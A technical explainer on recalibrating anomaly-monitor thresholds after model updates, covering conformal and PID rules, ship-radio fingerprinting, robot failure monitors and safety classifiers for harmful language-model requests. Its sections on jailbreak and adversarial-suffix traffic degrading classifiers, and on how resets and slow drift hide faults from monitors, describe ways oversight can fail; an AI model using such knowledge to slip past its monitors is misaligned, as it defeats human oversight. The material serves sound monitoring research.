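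The z-score subtracts the average of the normal scores and divides by their standard deviation. It can set a threshold from 40 scores, but the expected false-alarm rate then depends on an assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution. For a bell curve, a limit of 2.33 standard deviations gives a 1% false-alarm rate. If a sensor's errors follow a bell curve, its surprise scores don't, because the surprise formula squares the errors. The same limit then gives a 3.8% false-alarm rate, and a 1% rate requires a limit of about 3.99. That limit also works for a new model version as long as the distribution keeps the same shape.

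Merlion, a software library for time series, finds the percentile of a score's absolute size and then converts that percentile to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (Bhatnagar, Kassianik and colleagues, 2021). A score at the 99th percentile becomes 2.58 whatever the original distribution looked like, so the researchers could use the same threshold for very different detectors. In their benchmark, they retrained the detectors daily or hourly but left the conversion and the threshold unchanged. The results therefore combine the benefit of newer training data with any loss of accuracy from the outdated conversion.

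Subtracting the expected surprise requires no fresh data, because the model's own probabilities determine its average expected surprise. The monitor then scores only the excess. In the sensor example, the old model's expected surprise is 2.11 nats and its threshold is 4.93, an excess of 2.82. The better model's errors are half as large, so its expected surprise is 1.42 nats. Adding 2.82 gives 4.24, the correct new threshold.

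The calculation fails if the model's predicted uncertainty is wrong. The overconfident sensor model predicts half its true standard deviation, so the same excess of 2.82 produces false alarms on 20% of normal readings. The calculation can also fail when the two versions' predicted distributions have different shapes. For the machine parts, an odd part's surprise exceeds its expected value by 1.98 nats under the perfect model but by only 0.59 under the crude one, so a limit of 1 nat flags every odd part under the perfect model and none under the crude one.

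Converting surprise scores to percentiles or z-scores keeps events in the same order, apart from the ties that percentiles create at the extremes. Subtracting each event's own expected surprise, which a language model could compute at each word, changes the order, so an operator who does this has to check the ranking again on the converted scores.

### A test on ship radios

A field study shows how much resetting the threshold can achieve when the ranking is still good. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, but the system does not verify the identity. In *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise the transmitters by small imperfections in their hardware. They recorded traffic in the Istanbul Strait in September 2026 and trained a neural network to distinguish 35 ships. At least ten days later, they tested whether a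 monitor built on that network could reject ships it had not been trained on.

The monitor measures how far each radio burst lies from the recorded examples and converts the distance to its percentile p in a held-out baseline. It adds ln(0.095/p) to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. Typical bursts lower the total and unusual ones raise it. If the total reaches the threshold within 50 bursts, the monitor raises an alarm.

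Abdul Razak and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on the original traffic. When they reused it on traffic from at least ten days later, the rate was 20.9%. They then reset the threshold using only the known ships' traffic from the first 4.7 hours of a 30-hour test period. On the remaining traffic, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%, and the monitor detected 88.8% of the trials with unknown ships.

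The ranking had barely changed. With the same networks, the AUROC was 96.7% on the original traffic and 95.6% after ten days, and the difference was not consistent across the five networks. But the scale had moved, as the average of −ln p over normal bursts showed. This average is 1 nat as long as the baseline fits, because normal percentiles are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. It was 1.00 on the original traffic, 1.48 when the test bursts came at least half an hour after the baseline, and 1.61 after ten days. An operator can compute it without any examples of attacks.

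The results depended on how much fresh data was used to reset the threshold. Using the first tenth of the known ships' bursts set it too high, with 2.2% false alarms and 71.4% detection. Using the first half gave 6.4% false alarms and 88.8% detection, which was no better than using the first quarter.

The study also shows why the threshold has to be set from data. At a threshold of 11.4, a theoretical bound for this type of monitor gives at least 21,000 normal bursts between false alarms, if the scores are independent and still match the baseline. Abdul Razak and colleagues measured about 108 in the later traffic.

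The network stayed frozen throughout, so the shift came from the ships, the radio channel and the traffic, and the study doesn't test replacing a model. However, the five networks differed only in the random seed used in training, and their refreshed thresholds still ranged from 20.5 to 44.7, although the scores were already percentiles. Some of that spread may come from the small amount of data used to set each threshold, but it suggests that even retraining the same model on the same data can call for a new threshold.

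### How a reset can hide a regression

In the ship study, false alarms rose fourfold because the scale of the surprise scores had shifted, so resetting the threshold was the right response. False alarms can also rise because the new version is worse than the old one.

Suppose an upgrade doubles the standard deviation of the sensor model's errors from 2 units to 4. With the old threshold of 5.15 units, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 20%. The operator resets the threshold to 10.3 units, and the rate returns to 1%. But the fault that adds 4 units, which the old monitor caught 28% of the time, now raises an alarm only 6% of the time. The reset also removes the extra false alarms, which were the only visible sign that the upgrade had made the model worse.

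If the fresh data already contain a fault, the new threshold can be too high to detect it. For example, the threshold might be the 496th smallest of the 500 scores. If every faulty event scores above every normal one, a threshold set this way on fault-free data would catch every fault. With four faulty events among the 500, the threshold is the highest normal score, and the monitor still catches practically every fault. With ten, the threshold is the fifth highest of the ten faulty scores, and a new fault of the same kind has a 5/11 (45%) chance of exceeding it. With 25, the detection rate falls to 19%. If all 500 events are faulty, the monitor flags only 1% of faulty events, because the threshold was set as if they were normal.

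The damage becomes severe once the share of faulty events in the baseline exceeds the target false-alarm rate. A lower target makes the monitor more vulnerable, because fewer faulty events are enough to fill the top places in the baseline's surprise ranking.

Abdul Razak and colleagues describe this danger in their own method, whose reset recognises known ships only by the identity they broadcast. An impostor transmitting during those hours would count as genuine and raise the threshold. Their data contained no attacks, and they did not measure the effect of one. They suggest using traffic from ships whose identity someone has confirmed by sight or through a port authority, or repeating the reset on later traffic and comparing the thresholds. The comparison would expose a brief attack but not a permanent one. In some cases, the scores alone provably cannot distinguish a fault from an update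 that arrives at the same time.

### Comparing the versions before the switch

Running both versions on the same events removes one source of confusion. The entropy part of average surprise is then the same for both and cancels:

average surprise (new) − average surprise (old) = divergence (new) − divergence (old)

When both versions score the same events, any difference in their scores comes from the models alone. Comparing this month's scores from the new version with last month's from the old one would mix the change of model with any change in the world. Scores on the same events show which version fits those events better, though a better fit doesn't guarantee better detection.

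Before the new threshold takes effect, the operator should score a set of labelled faults with both versions to compare how well they detect faults. For a fair comparison, each version gets a threshold that produces the same false-alarm rate on the same normal events. Berlin deliberately separates converting the scores from deciding whether to release a version. The conversion defines each score in terms of false alarms, and a separate comparison of detection rates determines whether the version is good enough to release. The separate comparison is needed because a detector that could no longer find fraud would still fit the converted scale.

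Testing both versions on the same events also makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose the old version catches 180 of 200 labelled faults and the new one catches 170. If each version were tested on a different set of faults, this drop from 90% to 85% could easily be due to chance. When both are tested on the same set, the operator can compare the faults that only one version caught. If the old version alone caught 12 and the new version alone caught 2, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time if the versions were equally good. Engineers can also investigate the 12 faults that only the old version caught.

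A labelled set covers only faults that someone has already seen. To test the new version under current conditions, the operator can run it in shadow mode, where it scores live events but its alarms have no effect, while the old version continues to raise the real alarms. The shadow run also provides the fresh normal scores needed to reset the threshold. At 10,000 readings a day, 6,400 scores take less than a day to collect, but a longer run is better if conditions differ at night, on weekends or between seasons.

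*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for supervising AI assistants that coordinate patient care, for example by arranging a transfer from hospital to a nursing facility. Each threshold has a version number and a permitted range, and the system rejects any setting outside that range. If staff override the system's decisions too often, engineers adjust the threshold in shadow mode, and clinicians review the result before it goes live. Updates must also pass regression tests. Wu and colleagues have tried the design only on historical hospital records, so there is no evidence yet that the procedure catches regressions in live care.

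A permitted range for the limit would have stopped the reset in the sensor example, provided its upper end was below 10.3 units. A range works only if a given value of the limit always means the same thing. For a monitor that scores in nats, engineers would have to choose a new range whenever the model's typical surprise changed. A limit written as a percentile would stay at 1% whatever happened, so a range that included 1% would never stop a reset.

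The operator should record the old threshold along with the model version, the baseline and the detection rate on the labelled faults, and should write the threshold in physical units where possible. Someone who saw that the threshold rose from 5.15 to 10.3 units while detection fell from 28% to 6% would ask why, but would have no reason to ask if the log listed only "top 1%" for both versions.

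## How can a threshold follow a model or a world that keeps changing?

When a model learns after every event, there is no installation date on which to collect a fresh baseline and reset the threshold. The operator can instead use a rule that adjusts the threshold slightly after each event. The simplest such rule depends only on whether the latest event raised an alarm.

### Running the rule by hand

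Write q for the threshold, α for the target alarm rate and η for the adaptation gain. After each event, the monitor computes

new q = q + η × (alarm − α)

where "alarm" is 1 if the event's score exceeded q and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and a quiet event lowers it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Starting from 3 nats, six events might go like this:

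| Event | Score (nats) | Threshold before | Alarm | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 3.000 | no | 2.995 |
| 2 | 3.40 | 2.995 | yes | 3.040 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 3.040 | no | 3.035 |
| 4 | 3.10 | 3.035 | yes | 3.080 |
| 5 | 3.06 | 3.080 | no | 3.075 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 3.075 | no | 3.070 |

The fifth event would have raised an alarm at the starting threshold, but two recent alarms had pushed the threshold above its score. One alarm raises the threshold as much as nine quiet events lower it, so the threshold stops drifting only when one event in ten raises an alarm. Every alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, so the second event would have had the same effect if it had scored 34 nats instead of 3.4.

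### Why the alarm rate reaches the target

Adding up the changes over T events gives

q at the end − q at the start = η × (number of alarms − αT)

The gap between the actual alarm rate and α equals the threshold's net movement divided by ηT. If the threshold stays within fixed bounds, this gap shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The threshold can't wander off as long as the scores have limits. If they lie between 0 and B, a threshold above B produces no alarms, so it falls. A threshold below 0 produces an alarm at every event, so it rises. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) gives the resulting bound, which for a constant gain is

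gap between the alarm rate and α ≤ (B + η)/(ηT)

For scores between 0 and 20 nats and a gain of 0.05, the bound is 40 percentage points after 1,000 events and 0.4 points after 100,000. This is a worst case, and the rule usually gets close much sooner.

The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks them. It would also hold for a monitor that scored events at random, so it doesn't guarantee that the alarms are useful. Because the rule counts every alarm, true or false, it pushes the alarm rate back to α even during a lasting fault.

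### From adaptive conformal inference to PID control

The rule grew out of research on prediction intervals, where an "alarm" is an outcome that falls outside the predicted range. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) adjusted the percentile used to set the threshold, not the threshold directly. With a target of 10% and their gain of 0.005, an alarm lowers the working level from 10% to 9.55%, and an event without an alarm raises it by 0.05 percentage points. The monitor then looks up the matching threshold among past scores.

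Because a percentile always lies between 0 and 1, the guarantee no longer depends on the scale of the scores. With these settings, the alarm rate is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 events and within 1.8 after 10,000. But the working level can leave its valid range. After 23 alarms in a row, it falls to −0.35% and the threshold becomes infinite, so no score can raise an alarm for the next seven events.

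Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, moved the threshold directly, as in the table above, which avoids infinite thresholds. They also showed that the percentile version is a special case of this rule, with the event's percentile as its score. Their full method borrows from the PID controller, a standard device in engineering that keeps a quantity such as a temperature at a set point. It combines three corrections:

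- The proportional part is the rule above, which reacts to the latest event.
- The integral part reacts to the running total of excess alarms, gently while the total is small and very strongly once it becomes large.
- The derivative part is a second model that forecasts the next scores, so that the threshold can move before the alarms arrive.

The forecasting part, a second model that predicts the first model's errors, helps when those errors follow a pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, where deaths should have fallen outside the 80% range two weeks in ten. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, they fell outside the original range eight times and the corrected range three times. The second model had learned from the errors in other states. The long-run guarantee holds even if this model forecasts badly, because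 the integral part eventually overrides it.

### Choosing the gain

A large gain makes the threshold follow changes quickly but also jump around when nothing has changed. The right size depends on the scale of the scores, since a step of 0.05 is large for scores between 0 and 1 but negligible for errors in the thousands. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore usually set the gain to a tenth of the highest score in a recent window. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) uses a version of their method that replaces the highest score with the difference between the highest and lowest recent scores. If a better model halves the errors, the steps also halve once the old scores have left the window.

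*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that if the gain stays constant, the threshold will swing forever between levels that flag almost everything and levels that flag almost nothing. With a small gain, extreme swings should be rare. To fall from 3 nats to zero in steps of 0.005, the threshold would need at least 600 events without an alarm, and each alarm would raise it by nine steps.

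A gain that shrinks over time stops the swings, and the alarm probability converges to α as long as the scores settle down. But if the gain shrinks in proportion to T^(−0.6), for example, it is 250 times smaller after 10,000 events than at the start, and the threshold can barely respond to the next model update. A shrinking gain therefore suits a model that has finished learning. For a model that is still learning, *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) proposes running several PID controllers with different settings and combining them, instead of choosing one in advance.

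At a target of 1%, an alarm raises the threshold 99 times as far as a quiet event lowers it, whatever the gain. Suppose the sensor monitor from earlier sections, with its limit of 5.15 units, switches to the better model, which needs a limit of only 2.58. With a gain of 0.05, each quiet reading lowers the limit by 0.0005 units, so the limit needs more than 5,000 readings to come down. At 10,000 readings a day, the monitor spends about half a day less sensitive than it should be. If the model gets worse instead, the extra false alarms push the limit up much faster.

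### Sliding windows and weighted averages

Two older methods compute the threshold from recent scores instead of recent alarms. A sliding window keeps the last few hundred scores and sets the threshold at, say, their 99th percentile. An exponentially weighted average keeps only a running mean and variance, which it updates after each event:

new mean = mean + η × (score − mean)

new variance = (1 − η) × (variance + η × (score − mean)²)

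The threshold is then the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations. The methods differ in how long old scores matter and in how much a single extreme score can do. In the last column, normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the weighted average puts its threshold at three standard deviations:

| Method | How old scores lose influence | Effect of one score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
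| Alarm-counting rule, η = 0.05, α = 0.1 | Gradually, at a speed that depends on how many scores lie near the threshold | Threshold rises by 0.045 |
| Window of 500 scores | Full weight for 500 events, then none | Threshold moves up by about one place in the ranking |
| Weighted mean and variance, η = 0.01 | Influence halves every 69 events | Threshold jumps from 3 to 15.7 |

The alarm-counting rule stores no scores, so its memory is harder to see. Suppose the monitor uses the scale of the ship radio study, where each score is −ln of the event's percentile in the baseline. If the threshold for a 10% target is too low by a small amount d, the alarm rate is too high by about 0.1 × d. The average correction per event is 0.05 × 0.1 × d, or 0.5% of the error, so the error halves about every 140 events. At a 1% target, halving takes about 1,400 events, because fewer scores fall near the threshold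 and the same error changes the alarm rate less.

A window adjusts slowly to an improved model, because a few high scores from the old model can hold up a high percentile. In the sensor example, the limit should fall from 5.15 to 2.58, but it is still 4.65 when new errors have replaced half the window and 3.36 when they have replaced nine tenths. The limit adjusts faster when errors grow, rising from 2.58 to 3.36 once larger errors fill a tenth of the window.

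The weighted average adjusts up and down at the same steady rate, but one extreme event can raise it so far that it misses later anomalies for a long time. Like the z-score, it also relies on the score distribution keeping the same shape.

Gibbs and Candès's test on share prices shows that counting alarms to adjust the percentile can improve a sliding window. They forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks and set the threshold from the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years. With a fixed percentile, as in an ordinary sliding window, the miss rate strayed far from the 10% target on four of the stocks. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, this happened in the 2008 financial crisis, when the window still contained years of calmer trading. With the adjustable percentile, the two-year average miss rate on these four stocks stayed within the range expected from chance alone, and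 the method also did well on the other eight.

### Learning from outcomes on a robot

None of these methods can tell a false alarm from a true one. When a robot tries to pick up an object, the monitor can have more information, because someone can see at the end whether the robot succeeded. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) uses these outcomes to update both the ranking and the threshold.

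Their monitor watches a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each time the model chooses a batch of movements, a small second network uses the model's internal activity to estimate the risk that the attempt will fail. This score is a predicted risk, not a measure of surprise, but the threshold works the same way. An alarm goes off when the highest estimated risk so far in an attempt exceeds the threshold.

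After each attempt, the monitor refits only the last layer of the small network to the recorded outcomes. It gives older attempts slightly less weight and keeps the new layer close to the original one, so a few outcomes can't undo what the network learned before deployment. Scoring takes about 2 milliseconds per call on a small robot computer, and the monitor stores no past attempts.

Jadhav and colleagues tested the ranking on real hardware by replaying recordings of 434 runs of four such models on robot arms. Each replay began with 15 runs of one task, 10 to train the monitor and 5 to set the threshold. It continued with the task's remaining runs, then switched without warning to a different task or a different version of the model. After the switch, the frozen monitor had an AUROC of 53.6%, little better than random guessing, while the updated one reached 65.6%.

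The improvement took time. In the first ten runs after a switch, both monitors scored 53%, but in runs 21 to 30 the updated one scored 71% and the frozen one 51%. The updated monitor also beat one that was restarted from scratch at the exact moment of the switch, which scored 61.3%. Keeping some of what the network had learned worked better than discarding it, although Jadhav and colleagues planned this comparison only after seeing their main results. Before any switch, however, the updated monitor ranked failures less well than the frozen one, at 56% against 62%.

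The gains were smaller in simulation, where Jadhav and colleagues dimmed the lights, recoloured objects, moved the camera and weakened the robots' grip. The updated monitor ranked failures better on four of five sets of tests, by 2 to 5 points, and showed no clear difference on the fifth.

### Why the threshold should move only after successes

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* uses the rule from the beginning of this section, with the same target of 10% and gain of 0.05, but updates the threshold only after successful attempts. An alarm during a successful attempt is false by definition, so the rule controls the false-alarm rate instead of the overall alarm rate. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the false-alarm rate is within 21/N of the target after N successes, or about 2 percentage points after a thousand.

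Jadhav and colleagues also tried the ordinary version, which updates after every attempt, on the simulated tasks they had used to design the monitor:

| Threshold moves after | False-alarm rate | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 8.2% | 94.1% |
| Every attempt | 0.5% | 29.4% |

The low false-alarm rate in the second row is a bad sign, because the ordinary rule limits alarms to 10% of all attempts and far more than 10% of these attempts failed. The failure rate was 17% under normal conditions and up to 78% under the harshest ones. If the rule hit its target exactly, the two rates in the second row imply that about a third of attempts failed overall. A monitor that flags 10% of attempts can then catch at most about 30% of the failures, even if it ranks the attempts perfectly. The 29.4% in the table is close to that maximum, so the ranking was excellent and most failures were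 missed because of the threshold rule.

The 94.1% includes alarms raised just before an attempt timed out. In these simulations, every failed attempt ran to the time limit, so an alarm based only on elapsed time could have flagged every failure on one set of tasks with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The comparison of the two rules is still sound, but detecting failures early is a harder test. On a separate set of longer tasks, the updated monitor flagged 48% of failures in less time than the shortest successful attempt took, compared with 39% for the frozen monitor.

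Across the simulated tests, the overall false-alarm rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9%, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together. Under this compound drift, most attempts failed on most sets of tasks, which left few successes for setting the threshold. At a failure rate of 78%, a block of 60 attempts contains about 13 successes, so few that the bound of 21/N exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee. The overall rate can still look right because it averages the bad period with quieter ones.

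The method also needs outcomes to be recorded promptly and accurately. When Jadhav and colleagues reversed a fifth of the outcomes used to refit the last layer, the ranking got worse on every set of tests. They did not reverse the outcomes used to adjust the threshold, so the effect of wrong labels there is unknown, but a failure recorded as a success could push the threshold up. Stopping the robot at every alarm would have the opposite effect. No attempt with an alarm could then succeed, so the only successes would be attempts without alarms, and the rule would keep lowering the threshold.

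The real runs don't test the threshold. The rank formula requires at least nine normal scores for a 10% target, but the monitor had only five calibration runs. Jadhav and colleagues therefore set a target of 50% for these runs and reported no false-alarm rate.

### When the model adapts itself

In test-time adaptation, an image classifier keeps adjusting its weights after deployment, using new, unlabelled images. This can keep it accurate when image quality changes, but it can also ruin the classifier without visible warning. In the worst case, the classifier ends up giving every image the same label.

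In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) monitor such classifiers by their uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of the most likely label. They count inputs with uncertainty above a threshold as probable errors. A fixed threshold fails because adaptation changes the scale of the uncertainty. One popular method, TENT, adjusts the weights to make the classifier more confident, so its uncertainty tends to fall whether or not its accuracy improves.

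The solution is to keep 1,000 labelled images from before deployment. Each time the classifier changes, the monitor runs the new version on these images and picks the threshold that separates wrong answers from right ones with the highest F1 score, which is 2 × hits/(2 × hits + misses + false alarms). As in the comparison of two versions on the same events, only the model can change these scores, whereas the alarm-counting rule also reacts to changes in the world.

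The monitor then estimates a minimum error rate for the new, unlabelled images. It takes the share of new images above the threshold and subtracts the share of old images that were above it but correctly classified. If these shares are 30% and 8%, the error rate is at least about 22%. The monitor raises an alarm when this minimum, after an allowance for sampling error, is more than 5 percentage points above the original error rate.

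This requires no labels for the new images, but it assumes that, on average, the share of new images the threshold wrongly flags is no more than the share it wrongly flagged among the old images plus the share of new errors it misses. If a change in lighting made the classifier less confident but no less accurate, the assumption could fail, and the monitor could raise a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that only labels for the new images can show whether the assumption holds.

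They had such labels in their experiments, and the assumption mostly held after a short initial period. When they added severe noise to the images, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method they tried, and it raised none when nothing had changed. It also detected when a classifier had begun to assign every image to one class. The exception was a group of methods that adapt only the classifier's last layer. These made the uncertainty of different images so similar that it no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, and the monitor missed severe shifts. A new threshold could not fix this, but switching to a score based on each image's distance to the nearest class did.

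### Recalibrating safety classifiers

Old labelled examples become less useful when the world has changed and not just the model. Giving more weight to the old examples that resemble the new data may help. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on four classifiers that detect harmful requests to a language model.

Leong's method assigns each request a set of plausible labels. A label is included if 1 minus its probability is below a threshold, so the threshold limits how surprising an included label can be. The set can contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither, and the system makes a decision only if it contains exactly one. The target coverage, meaning the share of sets that contain the true label, is 90%. When the monitor detects a change in the requests, it recomputes the threshold from the reweighted examples.

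Leong switched from harmless requests to three kinds of mostly harmful ones. The table gives the percentage points of coverage that each classifier lost with the old threshold, followed by the points that recalibration recovered:

| Classifier | Known jailbreak prompts | Paraphrased harmful requests | Requests with an adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 8.5 lost, 16.0 recovered | 51.5 lost, 39.0 recovered | 32.5 lost, 2.0 recovered |
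| Text-Moderation | 9.0 lost, 2.0 recovered | 51.5 lost, 0.5 recovered | none lost |
| Llama Guard | 35.0 lost, 2.0 recovered | 71.5 lost, 1.5 recovered | 26.0 lost, 10.0 recovered |
| ShieldGemma | 22.5 lost, 7.5 recovered | 72.5 lost, 0.5 recovered | 44.5 lost, 6.0 recovered |

Recalibration made a substantial difference only for DeBERTa, and only on two of the three kinds of request. For the other classifiers, the reweighting failed silently. The method finds old examples that resemble the new requests by training a simple model to tell old from new. Each request is described by 768 to 4,096 numbers, and with only a few hundred examples, that model could separate the two groups perfectly. It therefore scored every old example as completely unlike the new requests and gave them all the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting. At least part of the small recoveries in the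 table comes from the formula itself, which raises the threshold slightly even when all the weights are equal.

Leong then compressed each description to 32 numbers before comparing old and new. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the problem returned for both models. Leong did not repeat this test on the other kinds of request.

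Even the good results may overstate what recalibration achieved. A set that contains both labels always contains the true one, so a system can reach full coverage by always returning both. Leong did not measure how often the system returned both. DeBERTa's coverage on the jailbreak prompts ended at 98.5%, well above the target, which suggests its threshold had become too permissive. The old examples were also all harmless, while the new ones were all labeled "harmful", so the test changed the mix of labels along with the wording.

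The detector that triggers recalibration also needs a suitable baseline. It compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a frozen sample of normal ones and measures the largest gap between the two distributions. When Leong replaced the uniform test traffic with harmless requests from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the detector's threshold on a representative sample of this traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong recommends replacing the frozen sample with a rolling one for long deployments, where even harmless traffic gradually changes, but has not compared how the classifiers behave under such drift.

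## How much of a fault does a self-adjusting threshold hide?

When a lasting fault raises the scores, the alarm-counting rule raises the threshold until the alarm rate returns to its target. Atarmla calculates how many extra alarms the operator gets before that happens. The work is a single-author preprint, but its main proofs are short enough to check by hand.

Atarmla's simulations use a target α of 10%, a gain η of 0.05, and normal scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With these settings, the threshold in a healthy system stays close to 1.28.

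### The extra alarms from a sudden fault

The rule's guarantee on the alarm rate came from adding up the threshold's changes over T events, where every value between the first and the last cancels. Rearranged, that sum is the telescoping identity:

number of alarms − αT = (last threshold − first threshold)/η

The left side is the number of extra alarms, beyond the αT that the operator expects. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) proves a general version of this result that covers many other rules with a constant gain, including the exponentially weighted average. With a gain of 0.01, a lasting shift of 2 in the scores produces deviations from the running average that add up to 200, after which the average deviation is zero again.

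Suppose a fault adds 2 to every score and persists. Once the threshold has adapted, it is 2 higher, so the operator has received 2/0.05 = 40 extra alarms. The fault will cause no more extra alarms after that, however long it lasts.

Atarmla proves this by comparing two copies of the monitor, one in a healthy system and one in a faulty system with the same random noise. Adding 2 to every score has the same effect on alarms as lowering the threshold by 2, so the faulty copy behaves like a healthy one whose threshold starts 2 too low. If a score is above both thresholds or below both, the thresholds move by the same amount and the gap between them doesn't change. If it is between them, only the copy with the lower threshold raises an alarm. That copy's threshold rises by 0.045 and the other's falls by 0.005, so the gap shrinks by 0.05. After 40 such events, each causing one extra alarm, the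 gap is zero and the two copies behave identically from then on.

The argument doesn't depend on the bell curve or on the target rate. If the size of the fault isn't a multiple of the gain, the total can differ from the formula by less than one alarm. For a fault of 0.53, the formula gives 10.6 alarms, and 50 simulated runs gave between 10 and 11. For six faults between 0.5 and 3, the count matched the formula exactly in every run. The simulations apply the update rule to computer-generated noise, so they confirm the algebra but don't show how real scores behave.

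On average, about 30 of the 40 extra alarms come in the first 100 events, so the operator sees roughly 40 alarms in that period instead of the normal 10. Someone watching then would probably notice, but someone who first looks after 400 events finds an alarm rate of about 10%, although the fault is still there and a threshold fixed at 1.28 would be flagging 76% of events.

Repairing the fault lowers the scores by 2, and the monitor raises 40 fewer alarms than usual while the threshold comes down. Each event without an alarm adds only 0.1 to that shortfall, so the threshold takes at least 400 events to recover. A new fault during this time is harder to detect.

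A smaller gain makes a fault more visible. With a gain of 0.005, the same fault produces 400 extra alarms, but so does a harmless shift of the same size.

The percentile version of the rule, from Gibbs and Candès, limits the number of extra alarms, however large the fault. With their gain of 0.005, each extra alarm lowers the working level by half a percentage point. The level starts at 10% and can't fall below −0.5%, so there can never be more than 21 extra alarms.

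### Slow faults

A fault that grows slowly to the same size produces the same number of extra alarms but spreads them over a longer time. If the scores rise by c per event, the threshold has to rise by c per event to keep up. One extra alarm raises it by η, so the monitor needs c/η extra alarms per event, and the alarm rate settles at

α + c/η

If the fault grows by 0.0005 standard deviations per event, the alarm rate is 10% + 1% = 11%. After 16,000 events, the fault has reached 8 standard deviations, four times the size of the sudden fault, and has added 160 alarms to the 1,600 ordinary ones. At 10,000 events a day, the operator sees about 1,100 alarms a day instead of 1,000, whether the fault has reached 1 standard deviation or 8.

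The formula stops working when the scores rise faster than the threshold can. The threshold rises by only 0.045 per event even if every event triggers an alarm. In Atarmla's simulations, the alarm rate was 90% when the scores rose by 0.04 per event and practically 100% at 0.045.

Atarmla also compared a sudden fault with a slow one. A sudden fault of 4 standard deviations raised the recent alarm rate to 26% before the rate fell back. A slow fault that grew to 8 standard deviations never raised it above 14%. Atarmla sees the same mechanism in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), in which simulated robots drifted slowly without their monitors detecting it.

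### Why a normal alarm rate is weak evidence

The rule keeps the alarm rate near the target whatever happens to the scores, so the rate alone can't show that nothing is wrong. A monitor can reach the target without using the scores at all. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm that sets the threshold to its maximum 90% of the time and to zero the rest of the time. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a repeating version as a baseline in its tests. For a 10% target, each cycle gives nine events an infinite threshold and one event a threshold below every possible score. The alarm rate is then exactly 10% at the end of every cycle, although the alarms contain no information.

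The 2023 paper also shows that a different measure detects this trick. For a 10% target, the measure gives a penalty of 0.1 for each unit the threshold is above the score and 0.9 for each unit it is below. If every score is 5 and the threshold is 10 for 90% of the time and 0 for the rest, the average penalty is 0.9, while a constant threshold of 5 would have no penalty. But a threshold that closely follows a growing fault also has a low penalty, so this measure wouldn't reveal the fault either.

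A correct long-run alarm rate also doesn't guarantee a correct rate at any particular time, as *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out. After a sudden fault and its repair, for example, the 40 extra alarms and the 40 missing ones cancel, so the average rate over the whole period still matches the target.

### How steady should the alarm rate be?

An operator can still detect the slow fault from its 11% alarm rate, but only if they know how much the rate varies in a healthy system. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next alarm less likely, so the binomial formula, which assumes independent alarms, doesn't apply. For 800 events, that formula would give 80 expected alarms with a standard deviation of √(800 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 8.5.

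By the telescoping identity, the number of extra alarms in a window is the net movement of the threshold divided by 0.05. In a healthy system, the threshold stays in a narrow band, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Its net movement over 3,200 events is therefore no larger than over 800. For windows longer than a few hundred events, the standard deviation of the number of alarms is

√(α(1 − α)/(ηφ)) = √(0.09/(0.05 × 0.1755)) = 3.2 alarms

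where φ is the height of the bell curve at the threshold. The standard deviation of the alarm *rate* over L events is thus 3.2/L, whereas the binomial formula gives 0.3/√L. Quadrupling the window divides the true figure by four but the binomial figure only by two.

Atarmla checked the theory on twelve combinations of gain and window length, and the measured variation was within 3% of the prediction each time. Gibbs and Candès had used the binomial scale in one of their bounds, which is correct but very loose for long windows. At 3,200 events, the binomial formula overstates the variation by a factor of five.

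This matters for anyone who sets a warning limit on the alarm rate. For a window of 800 events, Atarmla compared a limit three binomial standard deviations above the target, which is 13.2%, with a limit five true standard deviations above it, which is 12.0%. Neither limit gave a false warning in 40 healthy runs of 60,000 events, although 40 runs can't exclude a false-warning rate of up to about 9% per run. The results for slow faults were very different:

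| Rise per event (standard deviations) | Long-run alarm rate | Caught with the binomial limit | Caught with the correct limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 11.2% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.0008 | 11.6% | 12% | 100% |
| 0.0010 | 12.0% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.0016 | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |

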